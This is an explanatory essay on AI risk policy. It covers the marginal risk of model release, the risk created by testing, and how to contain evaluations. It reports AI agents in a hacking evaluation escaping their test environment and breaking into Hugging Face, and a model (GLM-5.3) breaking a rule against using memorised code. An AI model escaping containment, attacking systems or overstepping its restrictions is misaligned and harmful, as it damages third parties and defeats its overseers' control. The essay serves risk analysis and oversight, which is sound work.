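In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a hacking evaluation escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The attack did not involve misuse by a customer. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in.

The marginal risk of releasing a model excludes harm from testing it, because that harm occurs whether or not the model is released. If testing causes an expected $100 million of harm and release would add $50 million, the expected harm is $150 million with the release and $100 million without it, so the marginal risk is $50 million. Estimating the harm from testing requires a different baseline, in which the developer does not test the model in that way.

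A company that delays a model's release by six months for further tests may reduce misuse by outsiders, but it also gives its own AI agents six more months to escape. The tests themselves also create a risk of escape, particularly when testers switch off safeguards to measure the model's full hacking ability. A government that requires such tests would have to set standards for containing them.

After seeing GLM-5.3 break a rule against using memorised code, Irregular advised organisations to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it broader access, Help Net Security reports. The developer of a closed model may notice that its agents are overstepping their instructions and intervene for every customer. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has to keep its own logs, set its own limits and assign someone to monitor them.
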